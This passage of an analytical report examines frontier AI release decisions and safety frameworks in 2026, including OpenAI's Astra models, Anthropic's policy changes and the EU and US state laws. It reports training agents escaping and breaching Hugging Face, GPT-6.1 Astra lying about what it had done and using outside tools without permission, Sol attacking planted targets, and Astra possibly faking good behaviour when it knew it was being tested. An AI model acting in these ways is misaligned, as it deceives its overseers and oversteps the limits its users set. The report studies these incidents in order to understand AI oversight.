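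OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the attack looked like, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

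OpenAI says Astra, its next flagship model, had no part in the breach, but the accident still delayed the model. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then resumed smaller jobs under stricter controls and held back the larger ones for longer.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition from the *Preparedness Framework*. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

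- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both conditions existed before anyone tested Astra, which is an important point in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI also acted before it was sure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. The company paused any Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model. If it had waited for certainty, it could have spent those weeks under the old controls, training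 a model even more capable of hacking.

Constantin reports that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power. If other costs stayed the same, computing that once cost $50 million would now cost about $60 million. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra this way whenever the model used tools. It also required the monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol.

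On 18 August, OpenAI publicly described the training pause and said it was rewriting the framework. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. As the word "felt" implies, the pause seems to have been a judgement. The Critical threshold can't have caused all of the slowdown, because earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was already slowing its research to improve security.

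### The Critical designation

OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

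Experts at OpenAI then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several unknown flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the operating system attack took no more than 12 hours.

Outside testers got slightly less alarming results. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, and it solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks.

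So the classification depended partly on who interpreted the threshold. OpenAI had to decide whether one browser and one operating system amounted to "many" critical systems, and how much weight to give Irregular's results. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that Astra was only High. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which suggests that it took the threshold seriously.

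### A level without written safeguards

When the test results came in, OpenAI had still not written down which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, although its framework required it to halt development until it had. This is a serious objection to how the company handled Astra.

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August but didn't stop it. On 1 September, it published a standard for Astra's safeguards, which had to "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for the most dangerous attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In the same document, OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so nobody outside the company had a chance to check the model against the standard before that announcement.

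In OpenAI's defence, Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, and by then the new controls were in place. Nobody could have designed good controls in April 2025 for a model that would exist sixteen months later. But OpenAI could have published the standard in mid-August, before it had finished testing the safeguards. It could also have included numbers, because "robustly" is as open to interpretation as "significant".

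Without a pass mark, nobody can say whether Astra's test result was good enough. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. The real danger is probably much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also has filters behind the model and can close accounts.

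OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a criminal's encouragement. It added tempting targets to the security systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack those targets instead of doing its task. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to get into them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach.

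A model that knows it is being tested might also leave such targets alone. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and may have been pretending to behave well. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects more generally to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from the number of flags it receives on everyday tasks. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. On 9 September, six days after the release, it added a statement to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

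### Release with limited cyber access

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided they were sufficient. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. The leaders who judged the safeguards were therefore also about to launch a product they considered historic.

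The public received a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use its full cyber abilities. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

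A spokesperson told reporters that the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face breach and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can check how long the delay was or how much of it was due to each cause.

Releases at the Critical level soon became routine. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model built to find and exploit flaws, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which shows why defenders want access. Twelve days later, OpenAI released two more Critical models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, to ordinary subscribers. The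 Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both came with wider monitoring and tighter filters.

The framework permits such releases, but it has no level above Critical. A future model could be twice as good at hacking as Astra and still get the same label, so no new threshold would require OpenAI to reconsider.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

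OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, it announced that it would not. Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within what the user had authorised and on reporting truthfully on its work.

The fullest account comes from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

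Suppose a hospital asks such a model to tidy a list of patients. The model finds the job easier with an online tool, so it uploads the list and then reports that it did everything on the hospital's own computers. The hospital now has a leak it doesn't know about. Each fault makes the other worse, because people can only correct an unauthorised action if they find out about it.

But the model wrote better than its predecessor, completed more long tasks without help, and was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model that never gives up will sometimes get round an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI could have decided that the improvements outweighed the faults, as it did with the GPT-4o update.

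On the public evidence, OpenAI made the decision by judgement. It has published no threshold for honesty or for staying within authorised limits, and Jain spoke of a "bar" without saying where it was. OpenAI may have an unpublished threshold, since it said on 1 September that it had strengthened its alignment "thresholds". The decision also fits its promise after the GPT-4o update to block launches over deception even without a precise measure.

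The comparison with GPT-6 Astra probably made the judgement easier. When a new model lies more than the one already on sale, the company can keep selling the old one without knowing how much lying is acceptable. The weakness of such a comparison is that GPT-6.1 might have passed if its predecessor had been just as dishonest.

Independent scientists mostly welcomed the decision but wanted to know how OpenAI had made it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

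News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or dropped it. Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called it a delay. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. OpenAI gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters. In November, OpenAI listed the model among those it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

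GPT-6.1 Astra seems never to have reached the public. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hoped to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version before the final stages of training, for later GPT-6 models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Customers got their upgrade 17 to 47 days later than they would have with an October launch. The delay was a real but modest setback for a company that still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

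It is harder to tell whether OpenAI fixed the underlying fault. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem's cause. The model might become honest, or it might just learn which situations call for honesty.

### What outsiders can and can't see

| Case | Test result | Rule in force | Who decided | Delay or cost | Only the company's word |
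|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No review beforehand | Joint safety board approves first | Microsoft | None known | That approval came later |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | None published | The same, but insiders disagreed on whether it applied | Unclear | None known | What the lawyer had advised |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but uneasy testers | No limit on flattery | OpenAI | Withdrawn within days | What the testers said |
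| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapon plans scored 63%, against 25% without the model | Stricter safeguards unless Anthropic can rule out the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No announced delay; extra filters and security | That the safeguards met the standard |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands of unknown flaws found | No cyber threshold | Anthropic | About two months before a safer version came out | The reason for the restriction |
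| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Critical threshold, with no safeguards specified in advance | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Some weeks; about 20% more computing for monitoring | The length and causes of the delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest and less obedient to limits than GPT-6 Astra | No published pass mark | OpenAI; no individual named | Model never released; successor 17 to 47 days after the planned month | The scores and the bar |

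A company has good reasons to announce a delay, since it has to explain why a product is late and may get credit for being careful. It doesn't have to announce that it released a model despite a failed test. If a company had ten models fail safety tests, announced delays for three and quietly released the other seven, outsiders would know about only three failures, all of which led to delays.

The less flattering cases became public in other ways. The India trial became public about a year and a half later, when a former employee spoke to a newspaper, and the GPT-4o update did because millions of people could see the flattery for themselves. Even some delays go unannounced. OpenAI's board committee requested two that its chair disclosed only when he testified in a lawsuit. Outsiders can sometimes compare a release with the company's written policy, as a watchdog did in its legal complaint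 over GPT-5.3-Codex, but only if the company publishes the test result. Google, Meta and xAI are absent from the table, which could mean that their models caused no concern, that the companies delayed launches without saying so, or that they overrode bad results.

The tests are the most likely reason for OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company named specific faults and gave up a better product just before its developer conference. But a delay doesn't prove that a test caused it, and OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking careful. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and in the same week as a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents.

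The best evidence would be a launch date and a pass mark, both set before the test, followed by a failing score and a delay. None of the seven cases has all of these. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned launch month and poor results but no published pass mark. Claude Opus 4 had a written threshold and a worrying result but no known delay. GPT-6 Astra crossed a written threshold, but its launch date was never public, and the Hugging Face breach had already delayed the launch.

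## Can a company keep its thresholds when rivals do not?

OpenAI could give up GPT-6.1 Astra fairly cheaply because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Holding back a model just after a rival had released a better one would cost much more. Some developers' policies let the company loosen its limits in this situation.

### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Promising a limit costs a company little while no model is near it, but the promise may no longer be worth keeping once a model exceeds it. This is called a commitment problem. Suppose Larch adopted its limit on hospital attacks two years before it had a model that could exceed it. It estimated a one-in-ten chance that the limit would ever delay a launch, and expected a delay to cost $40 million. The promise therefore had an expected cost of $4 million, and goodwill from officials, customers and job applicants may have been worth more than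 that. Now that the finished model exceeds the limit, keeping the promise will cost the full $40 million, and Larch has already received most of the goodwill.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose Larch and a rival, Alder, each have a finished model that exceeds the company's own limit. Each earns $50 million a year from older models. If only one company releases its new model, it takes $40 million of business from the other. Each release also leads to attacks, which cost each company $20 million in lawsuits and lost public trust.

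| Yearly profit | Alder holds back | Alder releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch holds back** | Larch $50 million, Alder $50 million | Larch −$10 million, Alder $70 million |
| **Larch releases** | Larch $70 million, Alder −$10 million | Larch $10 million, Alder $10 million |

Whatever Alder does, Larch earns $20 million more by releasing, and the same is true for Alder. So both release and earn $10 million each, although each would have earned $50 million if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table includes harm to patients only where it costs the companies money.

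If the companies can check on each other, each can make its restraint conditional, holding back for as long as the other does and releasing as soon as the other releases. The figures stay the same, but a company that cheated would earn at the $70 million rate only until the other noticed, and at the $10 million rate afterwards. If that took one month, it would earn $15 million over the year, compared with $50 million for holding back. If it took ten months, it would earn $60 million. In this example, restraint pays as long as each company can detect a breach within eight months.

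Inspection would come too late to help if the slower company could never win back the customers it lost to the first release. A third company that refused inspection could also take business from both. A fine of more than $20 million for releasing a model over the limit would work without any trust between the companies, because each would then make more money by withholding the model, whatever the other did.

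### What the clauses about rivals allow

The idea that a developer could make an exception to its thresholds when rivals are careless is as old as frontier safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, quotes METR's original advice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under that advice, a developer could continue despite the danger if other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent this. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

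Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" measures. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although the exception was in a footnote and many readers thought the pledge to pause was firm.

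OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
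- Its safeguards stay "more protective" than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The last condition still lets a company weaken its safeguards almost to a rival's level. If a rival's filters stopped 60 per cent of harmful requests and Larch's stopped 95 per cent, Larch could go down to 61 per cent and still be more protective. If other companies with the same clause did likewise, the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself which increases in risk are "meaningful".

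Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The three conditions don't cover this step, so a careless release elsewhere could help an OpenAI model pass without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who took the clause as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update and for describing risks more clearly.

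Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 could let rivals' models affect Meta's release decisions. Under the framework, Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks, and the thresholds concern models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival already sold a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model would not uniquely enable a catastrophe.

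### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, which dropped a requirement to pause training if safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy's wording, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

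The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still commits to its existing safeguards against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. The new version only recommends this for the industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

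An appendix sets out what the company will do in three competitive situations. The first two concern only "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
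| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last situation follows from the other three, although the appendix doesn't list it, and a promise would be hardest to keep there. Anthropic would also need "clear evidence" that it was ahead or "strong evidence" that its competitors were careful. It may rarely have either, because companies keep their unreleased models and many of their safeguards secret.

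Version 3.0 does make it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain how competitors affected the decision in a Risk Report, a new document due every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If the comparison with competitors plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This gives the trustees more say than they have over an ordinary release, but not quite a veto over a particular model, because the reports don't follow the launch schedule.

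### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

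Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. By the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood favoured growth over safety. Third, one company might not be able to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

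Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and was giving his own views, said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He also thought the old policy gave staff the wrong incentives. Williams and Freund explain that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it.

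Anthropic's removal of its pledge is an example of the commitment problem. The company had left its higher safety levels largely undefined while they were far away, and it removed the pledge as they came closer. It could have kept the pledge and defined those levels so loosely that it would always pass, but it rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its openness about the change deserves some credit.

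### The critics and the later revisions

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking an explicit promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while Anthropic will attract much less attention if it says in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and still defends the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work.

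Their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Neither would require Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why the policy lacks them.

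Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He argues that good binding commitments are harder to write than he had thought because AI changes so fast. He adds that staff who must carry out unreasonable commitments may follow the wording and ignore the purpose. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules for models far in the future, but a weaker defence of removing the general principle that a company shouldn't release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable.

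Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, it clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and said this had always been true. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This states an intention but does not require the company to pause.

Other revisions affect who can check the company's reasoning. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement. The July version is a slight step back, because it requires the company to give the complete reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

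Anthropic has also met some of the public goals it introduced in place of firmer commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom the company rewards for finding such weaknesses. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but missing it would not have stopped a launch.

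### Whether a lone pause hands over the lead

The argument against pausing alone depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Suppose Larch is three months ahead of its rivals and they keep working. If it stops for six weeks, it keeps half its lead, but if it stops for two years, it ends up 21 months behind. Karnofsky had the longer kind of pause in mind. Most release decisions involve the shorter kind, and OpenAI's pauses over Astra lasted only weeks. A company can also hold back a release while continuing its research, in which case it loses revenue without necessarily losing its technical lead.

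For the argument to hold, falling behind must also make the world less safe. Anthropic thinks it would, because a leading company can do better safety research and has more influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this influence a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. But he adds that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, losing first place would reduce safety less than the argument assumes.

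Every developer can also see itself as the careful one. If ten companies each refuse to pause because the other nine might be less careful, none of them pauses. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that a company racing in order to set a good example makes others race too. He believes that even the best company's precautions are inadequate, in which case the good example may not be worth the extra speed.

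A pause might also persuade others to act, since a company that gives up sales is more believable than one that only publishes a warning. Williams and Freund think a pause could have prompted governments to tackle the collective action problem. Karnofsky expects a pause to have the opposite effect while the evidence is ambiguous, because people would think the company was raising a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone as a warning might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to promise it in advance. The disagreement is partly about evidence. A pause after a clear, published test failure should be much more persuasive than one based on private worries.

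The argument is a good reason for a company not to promise that it will pause for several years regardless of what competitors do, but it only weakly supports releasing a model that has failed a test when a few weeks of work could fix the fault. Even in February, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### Whether a limit that yields is still a limit

A limit based on marginal risk is designed to loosen when rivals release dangerous models, and there is a case for that. If 100 criminal gangs already have a competitor's unprotected hacking model, an equally capable one from Larch adds little harm, and preventing that harm with a strict limit may mean giving up a lot.

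But both companies can use this argument. Once both models are on sale, each company can point to the other's, so neither has a reason to withdraw its own. The exception also lets the company that cares least about safety lower Larch's standards, whereas under a plain limit it could only take Larch's customers.

A limit with an exception can still be binding in every other case, and OpenAI's exception applies only if OpenAI confirms that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The safety of such an exception depends on who can declare that it applies. The exception would be reasonably safe if someone outside the company had to confirm the rival's lapse, the board had to approve the change, and the looser standard expired after, say, 90 days. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but no outside confirmation or expiry date. Anthropic requires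 its board and trustees to approve if competitors play a major role in its reasoning, but it no longer has a firm limit for them to loosen. In both cases, the company that wants to launch makes the first judgement about its rivals.

### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

Calls in 2026 for developers to slow down together included an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and a September essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

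The first step has made the most progress. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. A voluntary accord between the White House and several AI companies recommended similar steps.

Embedded evaluators could provide the checking that conditional restraint needs, since they might notice well before a competitor could that a company was preparing to release a model over its limit. But an evaluator inside Alder can't help Larch if a confidentiality agreement stops them from reporting what they see. Both companies would have to admit evaluators and allow them to report a breach publicly, or at least to the other company. An agreement between rivals to hold back products might also break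 competition law, which is one reason to involve governments.

The other two steps have produced less. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the United States and China are setting up to report AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit what anyone may release. In November he was still outlining possible legislation on the pace of AI, including speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. In its October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

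Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a six-week delay. Technical staff will use the time for safety and security work. Newly trained models must now wait 14 days before Anthropic uses them for research on future models. Amodei called the delays costly and said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

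Anthropic paused voluntarily, nine months after it stopped promising to pause and less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This is evidence that a developer can withstand a short delay while its rivals carry on, though it is too early to know how much the delay will hurt the company. No published test score triggered the pause, and Anthropic can reverse it at any time. Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

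Some critics think no company's restraint can be enough. After OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". He called on governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Amodei wants a much milder law, but one that would also apply to his competitors.

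## What can law and outside auditors enforce?

A law can hold every developer to the same limit, which no company's own policy can do. But as of early December 2026, neither the European Union, California nor New York had set a level of danger above which a developer may not release a frontier model. The EU can order a model off the market after launch, while the two states mainly require developers to write a safety policy and follow it.

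### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that normally includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, their developers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply regardless of the developer's own policy.

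The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to add safeguards, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. But developers don't need its permission to release a model, so the Commission may be investigating one that millions of people already use.

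Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larch had a turnover of $2 billion, it would risk a fine of up to $60 million. If obeying the law would delay a launch at a cost of $40 million, a $60 million fine alone would deter Larch only if it thought the chance of paying was above two in three. An order to withdraw the model could cost Larch much more.

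The Code of Practice has no penalties of its own. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet Article 55, while others have to show this another way. A signatory that ignores the acceptance criteria it wrote under the Code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest defence. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

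### State laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a Larch model had a 3 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the law would forbid its release only if Larch's framework set a lower limit. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and it bans misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

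The state's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025). That is far too little to change a decision about a valuable model. In the example of Larch and Alder, a fine had to exceed $20 million before either company would make more money by holding back. The attorney general might count several violations in one launch, but would need at least twenty-one to exceed that amount.

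Enforcement also depends on finding out what happened inside the company. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, developers may not use contracts to stop these employees from going to the attorney general or a federal authority. Employees who face retaliation can sue, though Regulatory Oversight notes that the court can award only an injunction and lawyers' fees.

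New York came closer to forbidding dangerous releases. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

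| Law | Effect on a release | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers since 2 August 2026 | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer must follow its own framework and publish its risk assessments | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
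| New York's RAISE Act as amended, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | New York's attorney general, alongside a new state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 seems to belong with the two state laws in the table. In June 2026, OpenAI described the three as having common requirements.

### The incentive to promise less

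Suppose Larch's framework promises that outside experts will spend at least 100 hours testing each model before release. Larch makes ten releases a year, and about one time in five the experts run late and Larch releases the model anyway. While the framework was voluntary, each lapse caused Larch a little embarrassment. Under SB 53, two lapses a year could cost it up to $2 million. Larch could book the experts earlier, but its lawyers will probably suggest changing "will spend at least 100 hours" to "may provide input", which costs nothing and is impossible to violate.

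A law like this most constrains the company that made the most precise promise. A rival whose framework was vague from the start could release a model without outside testing and face no penalty.

SB 53 slightly limits a developer's freedom to write and change its own safety framework. The framework has to cover certain subjects, including thresholds and the use of outside assessors, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that weakens its framework therefore has to do so publicly. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of strictness for the framework.

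This problem affects the EU's rules less because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks whatever they have promised. If Larch deleted its promise about outside experts, the Commission could still ask whether its testing was good enough. A state could get a similar effect by setting a minimum, such as 50 hours of outside testing, and leaving companies free to promise more.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

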